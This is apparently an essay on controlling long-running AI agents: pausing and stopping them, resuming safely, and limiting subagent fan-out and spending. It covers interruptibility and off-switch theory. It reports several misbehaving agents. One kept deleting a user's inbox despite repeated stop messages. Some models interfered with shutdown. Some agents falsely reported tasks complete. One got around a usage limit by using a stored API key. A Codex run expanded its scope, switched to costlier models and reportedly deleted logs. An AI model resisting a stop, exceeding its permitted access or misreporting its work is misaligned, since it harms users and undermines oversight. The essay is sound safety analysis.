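Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's screenshot of what followed. At 6:01 p.m. Yue wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Yue later told the agent that it had stopped only when "I killed all the processes on the host" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

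Accounts differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Yue described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox".

According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost the original instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had beforehand deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found every one.

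Compaction can explain why the agent began deleting, but it doesn't explain well why the agent continued, because the stop messages were too recent to have been lost in a summary. The harness may have held the messages until the end of the turn, so the model hadn't received them when it chose its next commands. Or the model may have received them and carried on. A single long deletion script could also have kept running by itself, but the screenshot shows the agent issuing several commands, so a script probably doesn't account for all of the deletions.

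These explanations call for different repairs, but under all of them Yue was sending text to a model, and text can stop an agent only if the harness delivers it in time and the model then complies. The command that worked went to the operating system and depended on neither. The Singapore Consensus likewise advises developers to build stop controls "outside the agent's reasoning loop". For Yue, such a control would also have had to work from a phone, because getting to a computer in another room delays the stop.

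### Would an agent have a reason to avoid a pause?

So far the obstacles have been delays, missed processes and undelivered messages. An older theoretical worry is that an agent pursuing a goal would have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, even without any fear of being switched off, because it wouldn't reach its goal if it were stopped.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one in which an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal and has a 50% chance of being interrupted on the way. The agent can also make a detour to a button that disables the interruption. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 points and the detour loses 1 (invented numbers). The agent then averages 5 points if it accepts the risk and scores 9 if it disables the interruption. An agent that learns only from its score will learn to use the button. If it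 expected to lose points by continuing, it would instead try to get itself switched off.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked when a learning agent will avoid acquiring either habit. They call such an agent safely interruptible. Their answer depends on how the agent learns, and two standard methods of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) show the difference. Both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new situation *s*′, they move the estimate towards one of these targets, where γ is a discount on later rewards:

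Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action actually taken next

Suppose an operator forces an agent to turn back. Q-learning updates its estimate of the route using the best action available in the new situation, so the forced action doesn't lower that estimate. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, even if it was forced, so its estimates fall for routes where people often intervene, and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extended the result to idealized agents that no real computer could run, in deterministic environments that a computer could simulate.

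The theorem has limits that matter for language models. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a caution that it is unclear whether all algorithms, such as "policy-search ones", can easily be made safely interruptible. Policy-search algorithms adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, as does most reinforcement learning for language models. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that frequent interruptions can hold back learning, because the agent explores less. The theorem also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, not what happens when a trained model reads about a stop control in its instructions and works out the consequences.

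*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends safe interruptibility to groups of learners, says that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the hard part is training agents not to avoid it. That is probably right for a single robot, but installing the switch also takes a fair amount of work when a run includes subagents, timers and scripts on other people's servers.

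Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered an agent that reasons about the switch. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with 0 for being switched off. A rational human who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its better alternative, is then

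Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

which is never below zero. If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive and it prefers to leave the switch working.

In this example, whose numbers are also invented, a robot proposes to delete old emails and estimates an 80% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the owner will stop the deletion in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot waits because the owner has information it lacks, not because it has any special respect for the owner's authority.

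This reasoning weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever is at stake, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, and the robot does better by acting at once when *e* is above about 43%. If the robot is more confident, with a 99% chance of +10 and a 1% chance of −30, it does better by acting at once when the owner is wrong more than about 3% of the time. A robot that is certain of a positive value has a reason to bypass any human who might stop it wrongly. Sometimes people would want it to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

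The original treatment of human error in the off-switch game assumes that people make more mistakes when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The other assumptions are harder to fix. *Achilles Heels* points out that the result requires a correctly specified model of the reward, so a robot that is uncertain among the wrong possibilities can still resist correction. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the objection that a robot with other sources may do better by disabling the switch, learning from those sources and then deciding for itself.

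The game also treats being switched off as final, which makes it a pessimistic model of a pause. If the user will probably resume the run tomorrow, the agent loses only a day, so even an agent that cared only about finishing would gain little by avoiding the pause. It would have more reason to avoid the pause if the work were due tonight, or if earlier pauses had usually turned into cancellations.

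Later work hasn't settled the problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal review, describes three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions of rationality will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this sets back their other goals. It also discusses Benavoli's proposal to rank an agent's objectives in strict order so that it accepts a stop. This works only if the systems around the agent can bring it safely to rest.

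It is uncertain how well this describes language models, which nobody builds as pure reward maximisers. But *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete an unfinished task.

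## Resuming: what is restored and what happens twice

Resuming a run means continuing it from saved state after a pause, a wait or a crash. The harness has to restore what the agent knew without repeating its actions. Restoring knowledge mostly requires saving enough state. Avoiding repetition is harder, because actions such as payments and emails take effect on other people's computers, and the harness's records may not show whether they went through.

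### Snapshots and logs

One way to restore a run is to load a snapshot, a copy of its state at one moment. Anything that happened later is missing. Suppose the harness saves after every tenth contract and the machine fails during contract 27. The agent resumes at contract 21 and has no record of the six renewals it sent after the last save.

The other way is to replay a log. The harness records the result of every step. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning, but for any step with a logged result, it returns that result instead of carrying out the step. In the example, the program gets through 26 contracts in seconds, without sending anything, and then starts real work on the 27th.

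Replay works only if the program takes the same path each time, and a language model may choose a different action when it is given the same text again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) gives this as the reason that agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build harnesses, mostly use snapshots. A harness can still use replay if it also logs the model's outputs and reuses them instead of calling the model again. Temporal's *Google ADK integration* does this for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). It also supplies the time and any random identifiers, because a program that read the real clock might take a different path on replay.

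### The gap between the payment and the record

Suppose an agent pays the paper supplier's $900 invoice. The bank makes the payment, and the harness records it in the saved state. These events take place on different computers, so a crash can happen between them.

If the harness crashes after the payment but before recording it, the restored state shows an unpaid invoice, just as it would if the request had never reached the bank. Writing the record first doesn't help, because a crash could then leave a record of a payment that never happened.

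The engineer therefore has to choose which mistake to risk. Under an at-most-once rule, the harness never repeats an action whose outcome is unknown, so the supplier may go unpaid. Under an at-least-once rule, it repeats the action until it gets a confirmation, so the supplier may receive $1,800. Repeating an action is harmless if it is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, like setting a contract's end date to 31 December. For payments, people want exactly-once execution, which the harness can't guarantee on its own.

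An agent can often check whether an action took effect before retrying it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works, using six simulated services, nine models and 25,930 episodes. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation had not arrived, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the check found nothing and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of episodes. The agent saw no error in that case, so it had no reason to check.

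Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of the slow request unless the delay has a known limit. If an agent's first request never arrives, the agent has to retry at some point, or the supplier would never get the money. Suppose it retries within ten minutes. Now suppose instead that the first request is merely slow and will take effect after twenty minutes. For the first ten minutes the agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it retries in both, and in the second it pays twice. Waiting longer helps only if the delay is shorter than the wait. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

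A check that can't see recent actions may be worse than no check. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a human, and they duplicated 13% of actions whose outcome was unclear. When they had a check that missed recent actions, they relied on its result and duplicated about 30%. Automatic retries by the harness did even more damage. They cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, because the harness had repeated the action before the model knew anything was wrong. Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them about duplicates, since in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

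### Keys and compensation

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The bank records the keys it has processed. If a key arrives again, the bank returns the original result instead of paying again, so the harness can safely retry until it gets an answer. When Li gave every service this feature, the models used keys in 98% of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had either sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

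A key helps only if the service accepts it. In Li's standard set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse.

Compensation instead repairs the damage afterwards. Khan traces it to *Sagas*, a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga breaks a long transaction into short steps and pairs each with an action that reverses it. If an agent reserves stock, pays a deposit and then fails to get the contract signed, the system asks for the deposit back and releases the stock.

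Refunding a payment doesn't fully undo it. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while. Compensation also requires knowing which steps took effect, and a crash can leave that unclear. The harness may then refund a payment it never made, which creates a new error.

### When a model writes the request again

An ordinary program that restarts runs the same code and sends the same request, but an agent writes the request again and may give it a new key, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which restoring a checkpoint led the model to write a new reference number and duplicate the payment in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without a restore. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites another study, Rubicon, in which agents changed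 the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

These results seem to conflict with Li's, where agents hardly ever changed a key. The difference is probably that Li's agents kept their context, so the model could copy the key from it, while an earlier checkpoint doesn't contain the key. But keeping the context may not be enough for weaker models. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a small model could see the code that had failed and still gave new identifiers to operations it was repeating.

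Having the harness create the key, save it before sending the request and attach it to any retry is safer. But a retry is hard to recognise when the model has rewritten it. Trofimov and Novikov considered treating two requests as the same if their contents match. Of 30 harmful recoveries, this would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it. Two identical payment requests can also both be valid, for example when an office owes the same supplier $900 twice.

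Trofimov and Novikov's study shows that agents can repeat actions even without a crash. It uses recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents write short programs that perform several actions. If the third action fails, the first two have already happened, and the agent rewrites the program and tries again. The study estimates that 24.6% of such recoveries did harm, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample duplicated something. In the others, the agent deleted things, such as the contents of a cart that existed before the run, or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Idempotency keys don't prevent wrong actions that the agent hasn't taken before. Only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026, so the rate for current agents may well be lower.

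Saved state can also be intact and wrong. If an agent notes that all forty suppliers have confirmed when only 38 have, the harness will save the note perfectly and every later session will start from it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, try to prevent this by saving progress only on checked evidence. Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier can change its status. The framework raised one model's success rate on desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%, and a stronger model's from 75.2% to 78.9%. It also added planning and memory, so these gains don't show how much the checked progress contributed. (The section on unattended errors covers how often restoring saved state would have rescued failed runs.)

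### Six requirements for a resume

Khan set out what a framework should guarantee when it resumes a run, then tested five frameworks against those guarantees. The examples in this table are invented.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded point, with the state it had there | After twenty finished contracts, the agent starts on the 21st with its notes intact |
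| Effect exactly-once | No external effect happens twice, whatever interrupts the run | A crash after a payment doesn't lead to a second payment |
| Fork determinism | If someone goes back to a decision and answers differently, the new branch follows the new answer | The director approves a renewal, reruns it from the same point with "reject", and the second branch rejects it |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed state | A blank entry in the list of supplier names causes an error |
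| Consume-once | An approval works only once | The director clicks "approve" twice and the agent sends one contract |
| Recovery determinism | Identical records lead to the same decision about what to redo | Two engineers restart copies of one log, and both copies begin at contract 21 |

A framework that never resumed anything would pass all six, so Khan adds that the run must eventually finish.

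Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. A second answer to the same approval request may be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate new branch, which it should follow. Khan proves that no framework can handle both correctly if the two messages look identical. The person or program sending the answer therefore needs a way to mark it as a repeat or a new branch.

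### Testing the frameworks without a model

Khan's main tests use no language model. Short Python programs call each framework's save and resume functions with fixed tasks and values, so a model's odd choice can't be the cause of a duplicate. Each time a task has its "effect", the program counts it outside the framework's own state, and the stricter tests keep this count in a separate file or database. Khan crashes the program at chosen points. In the strictest crash tests, the operating system kills the process just after a particular save, so the results don't depend on lucky timing.

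The frameworks tested were the versions current in mid-July 2026. LangGraph didn't repeat finished tasks after a pause for approval, but it did after a crash, even when it had already saved their results. Khan ran a job with two tasks and five save operations, killing it after a different save each time. LangGraph repeated finished work at all four points where the job was still incomplete. It also saved malformed state without raising an error. When a person went back and changed an answer, it stored the new answer but acted on the old one.

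In the test, CrewAI ran a completed step again when it resumed, although its documentation says that it resumes "without re-running completed work". The final state still looked right because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the initial values. The counter in that state read 11, as in a faultless run, and only the outside count showed that the step had run twice. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, and the saved state would not have shown the second charge.

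LlamaIndex Workflows has two ways of waiting for a person. One passed every test that Khan ran on it, and the other repeats the beginning of a step, as its documentation warns. A fourth framework, pydantic-graph, couldn't restore a run that had crashed in the middle of a step, so the run duplicated nothing but never finished. AutoGen AgentChat, which Khan tested more narrowly, repeated no effects after a restore and rejected corrupted state with an error.

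No two of the five frameworks behaved alike. A developer who moves a payment step from one framework to another can therefore introduce duplicates without changing the step. Khan also ran 240 tests with real models to see whether a model would hide or cause the failures. In all 80 of those that tested a changed answer, LangGraph acted on the old answer.

### One approval, sixteen actions

LangGraph passes the consume-once test if the second answer arrives after the run has finished, but fails if several processes resume the same run at nearly the same moment. This could happen if an approval service sends its message twice and two servers each pick up a copy. Each process loads the saved state, finds the approval unused and continues the run.

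With 16 processes, one approval triggered its action 16 times in all ten repetitions. Khan varied the number of processes and the gaps between them over 720 runs, and the 720 approvals led to 3,970 actions. LangGraph doesn't securely record the approval as used until the approved step ends, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. If the step spends two seconds waiting for a model before it pays, nearly any process that resumes in those two seconds will pay too. Khan deliberately made the processes arrive close together, so the experiment shows that duplicates can happen but gives little evidence of how often they do.

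Khan's fix is a software package called REMIT. Before a process can act on a waiting approval, it must enter a claim in the shared database, which accepts only one claim per approval. The first process to claim an approval continues, and the others get an error before they act. With REMIT, each approval led to one action in all ten repetitions, including when the two competing processes ran on different machines.

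Khan first put the gate where LangGraph saves the answer, but the losing process got its error only after it had acted. The working version makes the claim when LangGraph loads the state. It is off by default because LangGraph loads a paused run the same way whether someone wants to resume it or just look at it, so looking at a run could use up its approval. REMIT also repairs LangGraph's handling of changed answers and malformed state. Khan doesn't report a repair for work repeated after a crash.

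Log replay is another option. Khan ran the same kind of job on DBOS, which records each step's result in a database. It passed every test but took 2.9 to 5 times as long to act on an approval. Khan killed the process after DBOS had recorded the result, so the test didn't cover a crash between a payment and its record. Khan notes that both DBOS and Temporal still rely on keys in that case. The promise on ADK's DBOS plugin page of recovery without "duplicating side effects" is therefore too strong for outside services.

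### What Khan proved and what Khan measured

Khan's proofs concern an abstract model of resuming. They establish the conflict over identical messages, and they show that a reference design satisfies all six properties for runs of any length and that most of the properties don't follow from the others. Part of REMIT, including the code that decides what to redo, also has a machine-checked proof, but the whole package doesn't.

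The findings cover particular versions and features of the five frameworks. Khan doesn't claim that the failures are common, that six properties are enough or that these frameworks are representative of others. An independent replication would be valuable because Khan also wrote the standard, ran the tests and built the repair, and the test code was available only on request when the paper appeared. The results may also date quickly, since two faults that users had reported in an earlier series of LangGraph releases were gone from the version tested.

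### Two designs that keep state outside the model

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long runs. Its first version kept everything in one container, an isolated environment on a server, and a failed container took the whole record of the work with it. The later version has three separate parts: a log of everything that has happened, the harness, and a sandbox where the model runs code and edits files. (Anthropic calls the log a "session", although it can cover many context windows.)

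If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool-call error to the model, which can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. The log also makes compaction less destructive, because the harness can fetch original events that the summary left out. In Yue's case, a log like this would still have contained the instruction to wait, but the harness or the model would have had to look for it.

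The design is better at preserving the agent's knowledge than at preventing repeated actions. If the last event in the log is a request to pay the supplier, the new harness can't determine whether the bank received it. Anthropic's post describes no general check for duplicate effects, so each tool would need its own.

Google's tutorial *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) uses ADK to build an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of onboarding. The agent sends a welcome packet and waits for signed documents. A subagent then creates the employee's email and Slack accounts. The agent waits again, this time for a laptop, and then sends a schedule for the first day.

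Saboo and Dong warn that a model given a long chat history after days of waiting may "remember" approvals that nobody gave. Their agent's position is therefore stored in a database, as one of six named steps from START to COMPLETED, rather than worked out from the chat. The harness puts the current step into the model's instructions each time it runs. Nothing runs during the waits. When the employee signs, the signing service sends a message called a webhook. The harness then changes the step to DOCUMENTS_SIGNED and wakes the agent.

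This is a good way to store progress, partly because a person can see where the run is by reading one word. The tutorial tests it without waiting two weeks. In one test, the user asks to skip the signatures and the agent has to refuse. Another simulates a 48-hour wait for the laptop by setting the stored step directly, then checks that the agent still has the employee's details.

Neither test covers a repeated message. The code sets the step to DOCUMENTS_SIGNED whenever the webhook arrives, whatever the current step is. If the signing service resends its message after the accounts exist, the run moves back to that step and the agent may try to create them again. Accepting the message only at the step WELCOME_SENT would stop late repeats, but handling two simultaneous messages would also require something like REMIT's claim.

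Here too, a crash can still come between an action and the record of it. Saboo and Dong note that a crash just after the welcome packet loses nothing, because the tool has already saved the new step. But if a real version of that tool crashed after sending the email and before saving the step, the resumed agent would send a second packet. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* is more cautious than the tutorial, warning that tools run at least once and may run again after a resume. It advises developers to add their own check where a repeat would do harm, as with purchases.

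### When the world has changed

A run can restore its state perfectly, repeat nothing and still do the wrong thing if the facts changed during the pause. Suppose the agent waits three weeks for a director to approve the paper contract at $400 a month. The checkpoint won't include any changes made in that time, even if the supplier raises the price to $460, a colleague edits the contract file, the finance department withdraws the agent's access to the payment system, and the office manager decides to use less paper.

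Replaying a log can make the problem harder to notice. If the agent looked up the price before the pause, the replay returns the recorded $400, because a replay is meant to reproduce what happened. To get the current price, the harness has to look it up again as a new step after the replay ends.

Idempotency keys help in one case, when a retry uses the same key but a new price. The billing service in Li's tests, modelled on the payments company Stripe, rejects a key reused with different details, so the retry would fail instead of causing a second payment. But if a service deletes old keys during a long pause, it will treat even an identical retry as new.

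On waking, a run should check:

1. whether anyone has cancelled it, and whether another process has already resumed it;
2. what happened to every request that has no recorded result, before it sends anything new;
3. whether the supervisor has sent new instructions, the deadline has passed or somebody has done the work by hand;
4. what exactly each saved approval covers, including the price, and whether it has expired;
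5. whether its accounts and permissions still allow the next action;
6. whether the prices, addresses and files that the next action depends on are still the same;
7. whether the harness, the tools or the model have changed since the checkpoint. (ADK doesn't support changing a stopped workflow before resuming it.)

Ordinary code can do much of this checking. It is better to check each fact just before the action that depends on it, especially if the action is hard to undo. Checking every fact at once would be wasteful. For example, forty contracts with ten facts each would need 400 lookups, and some answers would be out of date again before the agent used them.

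Even then, the price could change between the check and the signature. If the supplier's system supports conditional requests, the agent can ask it to renew the contract only if the price is still $400. The system then checks the price and, if it matches, renews the contract in a single operation, so the price can't change in between.

Wu and colleagues' "invalidated" status would be useful here, since a fact that the agent verified before the pause can no longer count as verified once new evidence contradicts it. Some process still has to find that evidence, and their benchmarks use tasks without long waits.

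A change in the supervisor's wishes is the hardest to detect, because it may not be written down anywhere. Silence is good evidence that an instruction still stands after an hour's pause, but much weaker evidence after three weeks. After a pause that long, a sensible harness would have the agent send a short message describing the next external action it plans to take, then wait for an answer. The office manager would spend a minute replying and the renewal might be delayed by a day, which seems better than risking a year's contract for paper that nobody wants.

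## Splitting one instruction into many child tasks

Fan-out is the splitting of one task into several child tasks that run in parallel. Suppose the office manager tells the agent to renew all forty supplier contracts and put the new terms in one table. (This case, too, is invented.)

The agent first splits the job into child tasks, either one per contract or one per stage, with separate subagents for reading contracts, checking prices and writing emails. Splitting by contract works better because one contract rarely depends on another, while a subagent can't send an email until another has checked the price. The agent then sends each subagent a message with the file to open, the highest acceptable price and the result to send back, and the subagents work at the same time.

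The agent can't finish collecting results until the slowest child is done. If each of forty children has a 5% chance of getting stuck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The agent therefore needs a rule for missing results, such as reporting 39 renewals and one failure. The last step is to merge the results, which here only means putting forty rows into a table, but even this can miss connections between files. If one supplier has just bought another, a joint contract might be cheaper, and no subagent could detect that from a single file.

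### From nine tasks to 819

An engineer can fix the split in advance, for example by writing a program that creates one child task for each row of a spreadsheet. Or the model can decide how to split the job while it runs, and its subagents can create subagents of their own. A blog post on agent design by syhya (2026) restates Anthropic's 2024 version of this distinction, between a "workflow", which follows a path set by code written beforehand, and an "agent", in which the model decides its own process.

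With an open plan, nobody knows the number of tasks at the start. If every task creates *b* children, and this continues for *d* levels, the number of child tasks is

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = *b*(*b*^*d* − 1) / (*b* − 1)

for any *b* above 1. Nine children per task make 9 tasks on one level, 90 over two, 819 over three and 7,380 over four. Of the 819, 729 are on the bottom level, where three agents stand between the task and the person who gave the instruction.

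Real trees are less regular. If the main agent creates *b* children and each child, at every level, creates *m* more on average, the expected total is *b*/(1 − *m*), provided *m* is below 1. For *b* = 9, that gives 18 tasks when *m* is 0.5, 90 when it is 0.9 and 900 when it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. A slight increase in how often a model delegates can therefore add hundreds of tasks to a run, even though no single agent decides to create that many.

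Harnesses can limit this growth in several ways:

| Limit on | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The number of levels | One agent can still create hundreds of children directly |
| Children per task | The number *b* | The total still multiplies from level to level |
| Total count | All the child tasks in a run | Each task can still be expensive |
| Simultaneous agents | How many work at once, and so how fast they spend | Queued tasks start as others finish, so the total can keep growing |

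Suppose each of the 819 tasks takes ten minutes. They take an hour and a half with 100 agents running at once, and almost three days with two. The token bill is the same, but the supervisor has far longer to notice a problem when only two agents run at once. A limit on simultaneous agents can also deadlock a run if it counts parents that are waiting for their children to finish. With a limit of two, a main agent and one child fill both places, and the child waits forever for a grandchild that can't start.

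A limit on the total number of children works only if the harness keeps one count for the whole run and checks it before creating each child. If every agent counts only its own children, a "limit of nine" is a limit on *b*, the number of children per agent. It is also safer to enforce the limit in code, because a model might not follow a written instruction. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one participant suggests Codex settings that cap simultaneous subagents at two but rely on a written instruction to stop subagents from creating more subagents.

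### Context: a fresh start or the whole history

The harness or the parent has to choose how much of the parent's context, permissions and budget to pass on to each child.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives each subagent a fresh context, which Willison treats as the usual pattern. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of finding out how an existing service handles logins while building something else. The main agent needs the answer, but not the twenty files read to find it.

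Codex had the opposite default when the forum discussion took place. A child received all of the parent's retained conversation, apart from material such as reasoning and tool-call records, according to a participant who had Codex examine its own public source code. Another user had left an agent coordinating work overnight in an old session with a long history, and woke to find 4% of the usage allowance left. The same set-up had also run on a second machine in a new session. The two machines had created 360 and 352 subagents, but the one with the old session had used 2.6 times as much of the allowance as the other.

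This is user testing on two machines, with no published token counts. The same post also says that the wife's machine used half as much, which doesn't quite match 2.6. Part of the difference must come from the main agent, which was itself working with the longer history. The mechanism is better supported than the number, because anyone can read the code. With a history of 200,000 tokens, 360 full copies would put 72 million tokens into the children's contexts before any of them did any work. (The section on runaway resource use explains how long contexts add to the cost after that.)

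A child that receives a copy of the whole history can also mistake old material for its own assignment, since the history may contain abandoned plans and requests that somebody else is already handling. The settings suggested on the forum also stop children from inheriting Codex's Ultra mode, in which an agent splits up work on its own initiative. A child that inherits this mode raises *m* in the formula above.

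A subagent that receives too little context may never learn about a limit. If the manager told the main agent not to accept contracts longer than a year, and the main agent leaves this out of the assignment, the subagent could sign a three-year contract without violating its instructions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four agents in which no agent had all the facts. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong choice, and the facts that each agent held alone pointed to the right one. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Discussion didn't make up for splitting the facts, because agents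 kept facts to themselves or gave way once the group seemed to agree. The shared facts were misleading by design, so groups should do better on ordinary work.

### Permission and budget

A subagent that only has to read contracts doesn't need to send email. If it inherits the parent's email access, it may write to a supplier about an unclear clause, and eight subagents may send eight such emails. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists the ability to restrict subagents as one reason to use them. Approvals need even more care, because if the director approved one contract at $400 and every child inherits a note saying "approved", forty contracts could go out on one approval.

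A child task with too little permission may get stuck waiting for an answer to a question that nobody sees, or guess a price because it can't open the price list. The simplest sound rule is to give each child a subset of its parent's permissions, chosen for its task.

Budgets fail in a similar way. If a run has a $50 limit and each of its 819 children inherits a copy, together they can spend $40,950. If the harness divides the $50 equally, each child gets about six cents and probably stops before finishing anything. A shared pool avoids both problems, but the first few children can empty it. The harness should therefore reserve some of the money for merging, or it may run out before any agent has combined the results.

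Since version 0.142.0, in June 2026, Codex has had an optional shared pool, which Vaughan describes in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* as a ceiling on tokens across all the agents in a session. In Claude Code, subagents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

Such a pool can only count spending that goes through the harness. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports splitting the analysis of many images and videos among ten Codex sessions. One session reached its subscription limit, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key stored in the working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day and cost about $453. None of the requests appeared in Codex's log, and the user found them on the billing page. The month's bill was $812.47, although the user had set a limit of $600. Keeping the key out of the folder would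 have prevented this spending, which a budget on each session would have missed.

The choice of model also affects what a child costs. Vaughan (2026) found that Codex's command for creating a child had no field for the model or the amount of reasoning, so an expensive parent got equally expensive children even for trivial work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI要给Codex、ChatGPT Work付费用户集体回血了* (2026) describes a list of fixed Codex faults that OpenAI published at the end of August. Smaller models had sometimes picked stronger, more expensive helpers without the user asking, and some parents had put their subagents into a fast mode that the parents weren't using themselves.

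### The run with 826 child tasks

A Codex run on 10 July 2026 shows the most of these problems at once. The public account is a short article, *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), which says the case became public on 26 September. The article doesn't name the user or quote any reply from OpenAI about this run.

According to Cross, the user asked Codex, running GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, to validate the interface of one product module. The agent created 826 child tasks and switched to GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra, which is more capable and more expensive, without having to ask. The work spread to backend infrastructure, OAuth (a standard way of granting access to an account), usage metering, security hardening, audits, certification, implementation and release. The user had no spending limit or alert, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

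Cross also reports that one cluster of 104 tasks logged about 147.9 billion tokens on the user's computer. This is the only figure available for checking the cost estimate, and it raises doubts about it. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6系列模型，主打性价比与多智能体协作* (2026). Even at the input price, 147.9 billion tokens would cost about $740,000. The $78,000 estimate would mean an average of 53 cents per million tokens, which is possible if nearly all of them were repeated context, since providers usually charge much less for that. But the whole estimate would then be spent on these 104 tasks, which were only an eighth of the total.

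The counts may also be too high. They come to 1.4 billion tokens per child. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes another heavy run, which lasted 23 hours. Its 22 long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion tokens, or about 106 million each. The children in the Codex run would have used 13 times as much each. One possible explanation is that the counters included inherited history again for every child. Cross gives only an estimate, not an invoice, so the real charge could be quite different.

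Other parts of the story fit what OpenAI has admitted about Codex. After complaints in late June, the company found several causes of excessive usage. 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that one was faulty task splitting, which created extra subtasks. But OpenAI had undone the changes responsible by 30 June, ten days before this run. The August list of faults includes upgrades to more expensive models that users hadn't requested, but this run isn't on it. GPT-5.6 came out on the day of the run, so a switch to it is possible.

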